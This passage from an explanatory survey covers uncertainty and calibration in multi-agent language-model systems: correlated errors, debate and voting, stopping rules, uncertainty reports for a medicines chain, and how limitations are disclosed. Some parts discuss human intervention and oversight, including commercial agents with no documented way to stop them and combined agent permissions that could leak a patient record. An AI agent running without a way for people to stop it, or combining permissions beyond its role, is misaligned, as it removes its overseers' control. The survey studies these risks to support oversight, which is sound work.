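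*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate what the models share, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters whose answers varied independently but stayed close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors.

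Giving copies of one model different roles may not make their errors much more independent. Huang and colleagues estimated that sharing a model family raised the correlation between two agents' correctness by about 0.10, while sharing a prompting role raised it by only 0.01. The model-family estimate is tentative because they also report that model family explains none of the variation between pairs, which does not fit an effect of that size.

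Rerunning the whole system does not replace having independent agents. Chen and colleagues tested a score based on how often repeated runs gave the same final answer. On one framework, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.57 for every combination of model and task, barely better than guessing.

Agents on unrelated models can still fail together if they all read the same outdated leaflet. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave false information to some of a group of three agents. With Llama-3.3-70B and 114 questions on ethics, accuracy was:

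| Misinformed agents | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| One | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Two | 35.1% | 56.1% |

When three agents voted without debate, two well-informed agents could outvote one misinformed agent, but two misinformed agents usually outvoted the third. Debate often spread a single agent's false information to the others, but when two agents were misinformed, it gave the third a chance to correct them. On a set of common-sense questions, however, debate made no clear difference when two agents were misinformed, and it lowered accuracy when one was.

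Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, isolated the effect of agents reading each other's responses. In the debate condition, three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's responses and answered again, for three rounds. In the control, the agents reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the others'. With each of three small open-weight models, debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than the control. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote on the first answers with two of the models, and there was no clear difference with the third.

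Many agents seem to settle on a new answer before working out the reasons for it. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Of the agents that later changed their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer when forced, compared with 13% to 35% in the control. The reasoning such an agent then writes in support of the majority is therefore weak evidence that it checked the majority's argument.

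Theorists disagree about whether debate should improve accuracy. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that update their beliefs by counting their peers' answers. In that model, average accuracy is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next round equals its current value, so debate can increase agreement without making the agents more accurate on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a model in which agents use their peers' responses to infer an underlying concept, and debate can improve accuracy more than voting does. Batra and colleagues' agents did more than count answers, since the reasoning in a message influenced them more than the bare answer did, but they still gained little accuracy.

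### How many independent votes a panel is worth

If every pair of votes has the same correlation $\rho$, the standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Five votes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent votes. As the number of votes $m$ grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two, however many agents vote.

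Batra and colleagues applied the formula to whether agents were right or wrong on questions where they had initially disagreed. After 12 rounds of debate, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. These figures imply correlations of at least 0.90 with debate and no more than 0.38 without it.

The same limit applies to larger and more varied panels. Huang and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.35 between agents that had different models and roles and did not communicate. If that held for every pair, 20 agents would be equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Arranging the agents in a chain, where each sees all the earlier answers, raised the estimated correlation by 0.18, which would lower the equivalent to 1.8 votes.

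The formula is based on how much the average of the votes varies, so it does not give the probability that a unanimous panel is right. Suppose that five analysts, each with 70% accuracy, all give one analyst's answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half. The correlation is 0.5. All five are right on 43.4% of questions and wrong together on 15.1%, so a unanimous answer is right 74% of the time. Using 1.7 votes in the log-odds sum would give 80%. A unanimous answer is right 70% of the time with copying and 98.6% of the time without it, so the operator would most like to know whether the analysts copied on the question in front of her, which an average correlation does not show.

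The formula also treats two agents that made different mistakes as if they had made the same one. An answer can be good even when the effective number is low. If one analyst finds the dose limit and convinces the other four, the panel has only one independent vote, but the answer has improved.

### What the agents would have answered alone

Huang and colleagues tried to assess agreement on each question by asking how the same agents would have voted without their neighbours' messages. They made 20 agents by combining four open-weight models with five prompting roles. The agents answered questions from five benchmarks, first alone and then with four forms of communication.

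On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 31.7% of the agents that had been right alone were wrong when they worked in a chain. Chance probably accounts for most of this. When a central agent read everyone's answers but the rest still worked alone, 23.1% of the agents that had been right were also wrong the second time. The chain itself may therefore explain only about nine percentage points. As with corrections to failed runs, a fair comparison requires several runs of each kind.

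The reported rates also imply that agents working alone answered only about 22% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. The argument's first premise therefore fails on these questions, as does its second, and agreement may reflect a popular misconception.

Communication helped more with school mathematics. In the chain, 54.5% of the agents that had answered wrongly on their own became right, compared with 24.9% in the arrangement where nearly every agent worked alone.

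Huang and colleagues' method, CAGE-CAL, trains a neural network to estimate the probability that the panel's most common answer is right. The network compares two graphs of the same agents, one from the run with messages and one from the run without. The graphs record the votes, each agent's confidence, who saw whose answers, and how often each pair of agents had been right or wrong together on similar questions.

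| Source of the panel's confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| Vote share after a standard correction | 0.070 | 0.726 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 |

CAGE-CAL was much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and it did almost as well on forms of communication missing from its training. But comparing the actual run with one without messages helped little. A version with only the graph of the actual run reached an AUROC of 0.813, and adding the graph of the run without messages raised it to 0.819, a smaller change than the variation between repeats. The results support using the pattern of votes and past shared errors, but they provide little reason for doing the extra run.

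### Weighting votes by confidence

Lin and colleagues describe two ways of using confidence in a debate. ReConcile gives more weight to confident votes and chooses the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{j} w(c_j)\,\mathbf{1}[v_j = y]$$

Here $c_j$ is agent $j$'s stated confidence, and $w$ adjusts it because models use the confidence scale differently. The term $\mathbf{1}[v_j=y]$ is 1 if agent $j$ voted for $y$ and 0 otherwise. DebUnc instead attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message, either in words or by changing the receiving model's attention to the message.

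If the agents are independent and their confidence is calibrated, summing their log-odds weights their answers correctly. Suppose two agents call a drug combination safe with 60% confidence and a third calls it unsafe with 95%. The first two contribute 0.41 each toward safe and the third contributes 2.94 toward unsafe, so the sum favors unsafe. This is the right result if the third agent found a dose limit that the others missed, but if it misread the leaflet and still reported 95%, its error outweighs two correct answers.

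Weighting votes cannot correct a unanimous mistake, because they all go to the same answer. Confidence may also be high when models from different companies share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When they chose the same wrong answer, average confidence was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. This happened on only 12 questions, and the rate of shared wrong answers was not significantly above chance.

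Labels attached to messages affect the agents that read them. In one of Batra and colleagues' tests, the prompt described the sender as having either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. A strong record multiplied the odds that the receiver would prefer the sender's answer to its own by 1.8, 2.4 or 6.7, depending on the model. Calling the sender a professor instead of a member of the public had a smaller effect on all three models. The records were invented, so the receivers were following labels they could not check. An accurate label can help an agent discount an unreliable sender, but an undeserved one would spread a confident error. Lin and colleagues report that, in experiments that removed one component at a time, calibrated confidence and a diverse panel appeared to matter most.

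A team can also keep some votes independent of the debate. *HCP-MAD* (2026) adds observers that answer without seeing the discussion, and it tells debaters to change their answers only if they find a specific error in their own reasoning.

Recording votes before the debate also means that an outside check can still tip a close vote. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven judges from seven providers assessed 600 pieces of code. The researchers replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the code. This changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions before the debate, always for the better, and in none after one round of debate. However, all eight changes came from two pieces of code.

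### When to stop a debate

Each round of debate costs money, so a team needs a rule for stopping. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts Wald's sequential test, a classical method for choosing between two hypotheses as evidence arrives. After each round $i$, a judge model gives a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents' positions match. The software adds up the evidence over $n$ rounds:

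$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{f_1(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)}$$

Here $f_1$ describes the scores to expect if the agents have reached a useful consensus, and $f_0$ the scores to expect if they have not. The debate continues while

$$\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} < \Lambda_n < \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

The team chooses $\alpha$, the tolerated risk of wrongly accepting a consensus, and $\beta$, the tolerated risk of wrongly rejecting one. With both at 5%, the limits are −2.94 and 2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once, while a score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93 and ends it without a consensus. With the same $f_0$ and $f_1$, a score of 0.65 adds 1.50, so two rounds with that score would be just enough to end the debate.

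Wald's guarantee holds only if every round provides new evidence. In a debate, the agents in the second round have already read the first round. If they only repeat themselves, the second score of 0.65 adds no evidence. Starting from even odds, the probability that the consensus is useful is then 82%, but the rule stops the debate as if it were 95%.

Morandi simulated this problem and found a moderate effect. With a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds, the error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%, above the intended 5%. The simulation assumed, however, that the judge's scores could distinguish a useful consensus from a useless one. The experiments with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters show what happens when they cannot:

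| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Vote without debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| School mathematics | Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 |
| School mathematics | Stopping rule | 97.0% | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Vote without debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| Multiple choice | Five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 15 |
| Multiple choice | Stopping rule | 94.2% | 32 |

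On the multiple-choice questions, debates under the rule ran to the eight-round limit 99.5% of the time. The judge's average score was 0.95 when the agents had agreed on a wrong answer and 0.93 when they had agreed on a right one, so further rounds could not establish whether the answer was right. On mathematics, the rule avoided most of the computation of a fixed debate, but a simple vote used even less. None of the differences in accuracy within either set of questions was statistically significant.

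Morandi fitted $f_0$ and $f_1$ to 40 separate questions for each benchmark. At 99% accuracy, 40 mathematics questions would produce fewer than one wrong consensus on average, so $f_0$ for mathematics probably rests on very few debates. The fitting was still useful for the multiple-choice questions because it showed in advance that the judge's score carried almost no information about correctness.

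Lin and colleagues discuss a possible replacement based on e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. If the hypothesis is true, a suitably constructed sequence of e-values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often someone checks it or when they stop. To allow for dependent rounds, the statistic would have to account for the debate's whole history, including how groups reach agreement when they are right and when they are wrong. Lin and colleagues say that constructing such a statistic for language model debates is an open problem.

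## What a report of uncertainty should contain

Suppose the medicines chain ends with the statement "confidence: 70%". The writer agent has to decide which cautions to keep, but it can't tell from this figure which claim is doubtful. The orchestrator and the operator can't tell whether another search would help. The patient has to decide whether to take both tablets, but the figure leaves out her dose, the one thing she could check herself.

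They also need to know what the 70% refers to, such as a single step or the whole task. In the ALFWorld runs where Lin and colleagues found Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in single steps too low, its forecast of whether the whole task would succeed was too high, by 42 percentage points over the last ten of 50 steps. Correcting the step confidence would therefore not correct the task forecast, or the reverse.

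### Calibration during a run

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to measure calibration during a run. At each checkpoint, which may be every step, the agent forecasts whether the whole task will succeed. Researchers compare each forecast with the final outcome, so they don't have to judge the individual steps. They calculate the error as they would the ECE for single answers, using the forecasts from all checkpoints in all runs.

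This pools all the steps, so forecasts that are too low early in a run can cancel out forecasts that are too high later. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap at each step. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several encyclopedia articles. At each of up to six steps, it could look up an article or give its answer.

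| Step | Runs still going | Average forecast | Runs that succeeded | Gap (points) | Gap after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −16.6 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +16.3 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +27.8 | +26.3 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +28.3 | +31.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +32.0 | +41.4 |

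The model was only about one point too confident on average over all 954 forecasts. A standard correction fitted to all the steps together lowered the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the last column shows that it mainly helped the early steps and left the late ones as overconfident as before. Two thirds of the runs ended at the third step, and 77% of those succeeded, so the runs that continued were mostly the difficult ones. The model lowered its forecasts for them, but not enough.

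Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the step number. This baseline estimates from finished runs how often a run that reaches a given step succeeds.

| Model and task | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) | AUROC of stated forecast and of step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 | 0.591 and 0.562, no clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 | Forecast clearly better; step number 0.495 |
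| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 | 0.533 and 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 | 0.293 and 0.768 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs. Only one model's stated confidence ranked the runs clearly better than the step number did. On ALFWorld, the step number was informative because successful runs tended to finish early, while failing runs continued towards the 50-step limit.

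Every run used a single agent, and only small models did the long task. Gemini, the only frontier model tested, did the short task, and its late gap is based on 13 forecasts.

In the basic medicines chain, every answer takes the same four steps, so the number of steps cannot help predict failure. If the checker can send a note back for revision, the number of revisions may predict failure better than anything the agents state. An operator should therefore check whether stated confidence improves predictions made from the revision count alone.

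### One score, several scores or a distribution

The simplest report is a single calibrated score, which software can compare with a threshold. Chow's rule, from 1970, gives the best threshold when the only alternative to answering is to abstain at a fixed penalty. If referring a patient to a pharmacist is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%. Calibrating the score can take little data. In the HotpotQA experiment, a correction fitted to 25 finished runs improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and one fitted to 200 runs almost always did. But more data did not make the score better at separating successful runs from failed ones. A single score also doesn't show why the system is uncertain.

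Reporting each source of uncertainty separately would preserve the reason for the doubt. For example, a leaflet may contradict what the analyst's model learned in training. Lin and colleagues point out that such a conflict calls for comparing the sources or asking a person, not just searching again. However, few methods can separate overlapping sources of doubt, so a percentage for each could look more precise than it is. A team could begin by naming the main source in words instead of giving each one a number.

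A third proposal is to use probability distributions. Lin and colleagues summarise it as requiring every component to report one for the orchestrator to combine. The paper they cite asks less of the agents. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, keep the distribution in the orchestrator and treat each agent's message as imperfect evidence. If $r_{t-1}(h)$ is the orchestrator's probability for hypothesis $h$ before message $z_t$ arrives from agent $i$, then afterwards

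$$r_t(h) \propto r_{t-1}(h)\;p_i(z_t \mid h)^{\alpha_i}$$

The term $p_i(z_t \mid h)$ is how likely the agent is to send that message if $h$ is true, which the team estimates from past runs. The weight $\alpha_i$ reduces the influence of an agent that is unreliable or repeats what others have already reported. Suppose the analyst writes that there is no significant interaction:

| | Safe at any dose | Safe below a limit | Dangerous |
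|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the note | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| How often the analyst writes this in such cases | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Probability after the note, with $\alpha_i = 1$ | 61.5% | 30.8% | 7.7% |
| Probability after the note, with $\alpha_i = 0.5$ | 48.5% | 34.3% | 17.2% |

A single score would give only the 61.5%. The distribution also shows that most of the remaining doubt concerns a dose limit, so the orchestrator has a reason to ask for the patient's dose. Under this proposal, it would ask only if the expected benefit of the reply outweighed the drawbacks of asking.

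This approach requires somebody to estimate the second row for every agent and keep it up to date. If two analysts share a model and the orchestrator treats their notes as independent, the distribution becomes overconfident, just as a vote count does. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and also that there is limited evidence that ordinary prompting performs worse because it lacks explicit probabilities. They expect their approach to matter more in long, high-stakes tasks. Their examples are design sketches, and no system in Lin and colleagues' core corpus of 120 papers implements the design. Papamarkou and colleagues intend users to have only simple controls, such as a confidence threshold, and not to see the distribution.

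A shorter alternative is a prediction set, which lists every option the system cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a robot planner that acts if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several. The error rate is guaranteed only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold for ruling out options. The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time, so four decisions with a 5% error rate each could have up to a 20% chance of at least one error.

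### The risk of failure and the value of stepping in

Even a perfectly calibrated risk of error isn't enough to decide whether to intervene, because the decision also depends on how much harm the error would do. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an e-mail to the wrong person, which may not be. Suppose an agent has a 20% risk of error in each case, and a human check takes five minutes and always catches the error. If opening the wrong file wastes one minute, the check saves 0.2 minutes on average and isn't worth making. If sending a patient's answer to a stranger does as much harm as losing 500 minutes, the check saves the equivalent of 100 minutes on average and is worth making.

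The quantity that matters is the intervention advantage. For an intervention $i$ after history $h$, it is

$$A_i(h) = E[U \mid \text{do } i,\, h] - E[U \mid \text{continue},\, h]$$

where $U$ measures how good the outcome is, including the cost of intervening. An operator can't observe both outcomes in the same run, so estimating the advantage requires experiments in which somebody actually intervenes.

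In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to predict the value of handing an ALFWorld task to a stronger model. They compared it with a rule that handed over tasks according to their risk of failure. On 300 new tasks, the controller handed over less often (35% compared with 48%) and more tasks succeeded (45% compared with 37%). The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

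Interventions can also do harm. Suppose that a critic's corrections rescue 30% of the runs that would have failed and spoil 10% of those that would have succeeded. If 20% of runs would have failed, the critic rescues six runs in every 100 and spoils eight. If half would have failed, it rescues 15 and spoils five. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that the result depended more on how an agent responded to correction than on how accurately the critic predicted failure. Even in favourable conditions, the gains were only about one to three percentage points. The paper recommends a small pilot to measure rescued and spoiled runs before a team turns on such interventions. Zhang and colleagues' larger difference is consistent with these small gains, because they compared two rules for handing a task to a stronger model, which doesn't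 need the weaker one to make good use of a correction.

A warning must also arrive in time. In the medicines chain, the best time to check the answer is before it goes to the patient. An operator therefore needs to know how likely the system is to be wrong, what it is about to do, and whether anyone can undo the action.

### How people read confidence statements

Percentages are precise, but people can find them hard to interpret and act on, according to research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Words may be more intuitive, but readers differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean, and small changes in wording affect how much they rely on a chatbot. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" consistently enough for standard scales. Including "possible" is doubtful, since a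 synthesis of 20 earlier studies found it was the exception to broad agreement. Negative wording makes people's numerical interpretations less precise.

Language models translate words like "unlikely" into numbers much as people do, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites evidence that a model's existing beliefs about a statement distort the translation. If the analyst writes that an interaction between two medicines is "unlikely", the writer's model may assign the word a different probability when the pair is familiar than when it is unfamiliar. A number with a defined meaning is safer for messages between agents.

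The effect of a warning also depends on which part of an answer it applies to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens, for relations within the answer and for the answer as a whole. Token-level uncertainty made people agree with the model more often, apparently without helping them detect its errors. Relation-level uncertainty led people to click fewer links and search the web less. The study suggests that people may treat a detailed display of uncertainty as a substitute for checking. Uncertainty shown for relations or for the whole answer also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, but token-level uncertainty did not.

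These studies concern single models, as does *U-Lens* (2026), which aims to help readers locate and respond to doubtful passages in long answers. None of them shows how a patient or an operator would interpret a disagreement between two agents, or whether readers would mistake one agent's confidence for the system's.

### A report for the medicines system

Suppose the checker in the medicines chain has the extracts and objects to the analyst's note. After one revision they still disagree, and the orchestrator stops. The report to the operator could read:

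| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Draft answer | The two medicines are safe together. |
| Source of doubt | The leaflets conflict. One sets a limit of 20 mg a day for the second medicine, and the other sets none. |
| Unresolved dissent | The checker wants the answer to include the limit. The analyst considers that leaflet outdated but has not confirmed this. |
| Chance that the draft is right | 83% (95% interval: 76% to 89%) |
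| Basis of the number | Pharmacists reviewed 120 earlier answers with a similar score and one revision, and found 100 of them right. |
| What would change it | The patient's dose. If it is below 20 mg a day, the conflict does not affect her. A current leaflet from the manufacturer could also settle the matter. |
| Next action | Send the answer to the patient. Nobody can undo this once she has acted on it. |
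| Suggested step | Ask for her dose before sending anything. |

These figures are invented, but a real report would need reviewed cases like these. A team that had only the 12% risk calculated earlier by propagating uncertainty through the chain could use it to decide which answers to review first, but should not present it as an 88% chance of being right. The comparison includes only answers with one revision so that it doesn't mix easy early answers with difficult late ones. If the checker had agreed with the analyst, the report should also have mentioned that both use the same model, which would have made their agreement weaker evidence.

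The writer agent needs the draft, the extracts and the checker's objection. The orchestrator should attach the objection in its original wording, since an agent that rewrites it may weaken it. The percentage is less useful to the writer agent because it doesn't show which caution to keep.

The patient could receive a much shorter message: "One leaflet sets a limit of 20 mg a day for your second medicine, and another does not. If you take more than that, ask a pharmacist before taking both." This gives her the reason for the doubt and a next step without using a percentage. The message should link to both leaflets, although the experiment on uncertainty displays suggests she might not open them.

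Lin and colleagues list the design of uncertainty reports as an open problem and propose judging the reports by what operators do. A team could give operators finished runs, some with planted errors, and compare the number of successful interventions, missed failures and false alarms when they see the full report and when they see only the percentage.

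## Stating what the system cannot do

A stated limitation is advance notice that a system fails, is untested or must not be used under certain conditions. Unlike a confidence figure, it is available before anyone asks a question. For example, a pharmacist who knows that the searcher reads only English pages can decide not to use the system for a medicine sold only in Portugal.

The notice should also distinguish known failures from untested uses. If it reads "not for children", the pharmacist cannot tell whether the system gave wrong answers about children or whether nobody tested it on such questions. Some of the builders Naik and colleagues interviewed wanted users to have clear boundaries of this sort.

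### Why the models' own documents are not enough

Companies that release language models usually publish the models' known limitations. Collecting these documents for every model in the medicines chain would not fully describe the system's limitations, because they leave out everything that depends on the agents' instructions, their tools and the messages between them. Even a single agent can differ from its model's description, since agents built on the same model may behave differently under different operating constraints (*Policy Cards*, 2025).

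Testing each agent separately does not reveal all the limitations of the whole system. Suppose a leaflet describes a combination of two medicines as safe for adults who take up to 20 mg of the second a day. The analyst writes "safe at usual doses", which its test allows because a pharmacist would know the usual dose. The checker is tested on finding contradictions within notes, and this note has none. The writer then tells the patient that she can take both medicines, because its test allows short answers that leave out technical phrases. All the agents have passed their tests, but a patient who takes 40 mg a day is told that the combination is safe for her.

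By comparing final answers with the leaflets, the engineer would discover that numbers were going missing. Until then, she would not know to require the analyst to keep every number. The fault also depends on how the agents are connected, so the limitation belongs in a document about the chain.

Other limitations also arise from the combination:

| Source | Limitation in the medicines system | Why separate tests miss it |
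|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The searcher can read patients' records and the writer can send e-mails, so together they could send a record to a stranger | Neither agent can do this alone |
| Loops | The analyst and the checker may pass a note back and forth until the orchestrator stops them | Each test covers one note or one verdict |
| Shared memory | A mistake that the system saves during one patient's run can reach the next patient | Each test starts with an empty memory |
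| Replaced components | A new analyst model writes shorter notes, and the writer loses more cautions | The new model may do better than the old one on the analyst's own test |

### What developers of commercial agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 agent products by 31 December 2025. Language models with web search helped produce a list of 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act through tools and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills, and to meet at least one measure of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The medicines system would not qualify because it does only one job.

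The final list has 12 chat applications, five agents that operate a web browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total. Each handled particular fields across the products, and at least one other researcher reviewed each entry. They used only public information and did not test how the products behaved. None of the fields records how many agents a product runs, so the Index is evidence about agent products in general.

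Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, giving 240 safety entries across the 30 products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with about 8% of entries in the other categories, a figure calculated from the published totals. The share of safety entries with no public information found was highest for the business platforms (66%) and lowest for the chat applications (44%).

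According to Staufer and colleagues, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety evaluations specific to the agent. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page also lists these four as the only ones with such evaluations among the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy. The count of four may be too high, since elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues list only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated system card. Their entry for Claude Code refers to a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, one of the models it can run on.

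Developers of 20 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent, but four other products could run autonomously with no documented way to stop them, which matters if agents get stuck in a loop. Nine products let customers choose among models from different companies, so one set of test results is unlikely to cover every combination customers run.

Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded at all, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A field marked "None found" therefore shows only that the researchers found nothing. They used "None" only where they had confirmed the absence. A company may have tested its product and kept the results internal, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. One of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and finding none may mean that none occurred.

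Even a developer with entries in all eight fields may not have told a pharmacist which questions to avoid. The fields cover subjects such as guardrails, external testing and rewards for reporting bugs, but none is for a list of known limitations.

### Model cards, system cards and agent cards

Developers have several formats for describing their systems, and the place each one gives to limitations differs:

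| Format | Subject | Content about limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model | Known limitations, intended use and test results |
| System card | A deployed system | Risks, measures against them and test results |
| A2A agent card | One agent that other agents can call | No dedicated field |

A limitation such as the lost dose limit belongs in a system card. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards focus on the underlying model and omit access controls, isolation, logging and rate limits. If a card omits access controls, a reader cannot tell which agents could combine their permissions.

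Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol, released by Google in April 2025, that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent has an agent card, written for software, which an orchestrator reads before deciding whether to use the agent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists 14 fields for the card. Eight are required, including a description and a list of skills. It defines skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at", and it has no corresponding field for behaviours at which the agent is likely to fail.

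A search agent's developer could state in the free-text description that the agent reads only English. If the developer left this out, the card would still be valid and the orchestrator would have no sign that anything was missing. Relying on developers to volunteer such details is risky. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined descriptions of 10,831 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, another common standard. It found 1,137 cases of unclear boundaries and 3,093 cases with no description of what a tool returns.

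Companies can sign their A2A cards digitally. A signature helps show who published a card and whether anyone has altered it, but a correctly signed card may still contain false claims, as Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) warn in *We Have All the Cards*. They probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 public cards, so the format was still rare on the open web.

A card also gives little information about what an agent runs internally. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A does not describe what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process. An orchestrator could therefore call a search agent without knowing that it is a chain of five agents with a shared memory. According to *AgentRFC* (2026), the protocol also does not specify how far an agent may delegate its authority.

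Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want a different kind of agent card, written for people. It would list the tools and other entities an agent interacts with, the agent's level of autonomy, and evidence that it has no more permissions than it needs. Engineers could compare these cards to find dangerous combinations of permissions, but someone would still have to test the whole system.

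A2A allows extensions to the agent card, so it could carry limitations without a new version of the protocol. A group of companies could agree on an extension that lists excluded uses and untested conditions. If they marked it as required, a client would have to support and comply with it before using the agent.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. The main duties fall on the provider, which is broadly the company that puts the system on the market under its name. The provider must give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these instructions must cover the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance", including:

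- its intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse
- its performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate

The duty concerns the whole system, so model cards alone would be incomplete if the provider knew that its chain of agents drops dose limits. A provider that had never tested the handoffs between agents would also find it hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, given results such as those of Sun and colleagues.

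High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the instructions must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret these logs. A provider that connects its agents through A2A has to add some of this logging itself. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) found that an optional extension links different agents' records, but that the protocol defines no logs that reveal tampering.

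These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems under Annex III, such as those used in employment or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems under Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

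The National Law Review names medical devices among the products in the second group. If the medicines system counted as a high-risk medical device, its provider would have until August 2028.

Suppose one firm supplies the search agent, another supplies the models, and a third combines them into a system and sells it. The third firm is the provider and is responsible for the instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, each supplier must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, though suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The rule does not specifically mention failure modes, so the provider should ask for these to be described in the contract.

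A deployer can also become the provider, for example if a hospital adapts a general-purpose agent platform to give advice that falls into the high-risk category. The platform's developer would then have to tell the hospital about "known limitations and failure modes", a duty that the 2026 amendment spells out. But the developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, in which case the hospital would have to find the limitations itself.

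CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's platform, where the developer cannot anticipate everything that customers will build and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. A contract can assign responsibility for a failure to a firm that lacks the information to prevent it.

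### How much to disclose

Fuller disclosure helps deployers avoid uses that would fail and tells companies that build on an agent which faults to guard against. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators false confidence. Developers nevertheless have reasons to limit what they disclose.

One objection to publishing a system's limitations is secrecy. EU law preserves trade secret protection even when a developer has to help a new provider. However, a competitor would learn little from reading that a system omits 7% of dose limits. It would learn more from the agents' instructions, which the developer can keep private. The greater commercial worry is that a company that publishes its failures looks worse than a rival that doesn't. A legal duty to publish that applies to both would reduce this disadvantage.

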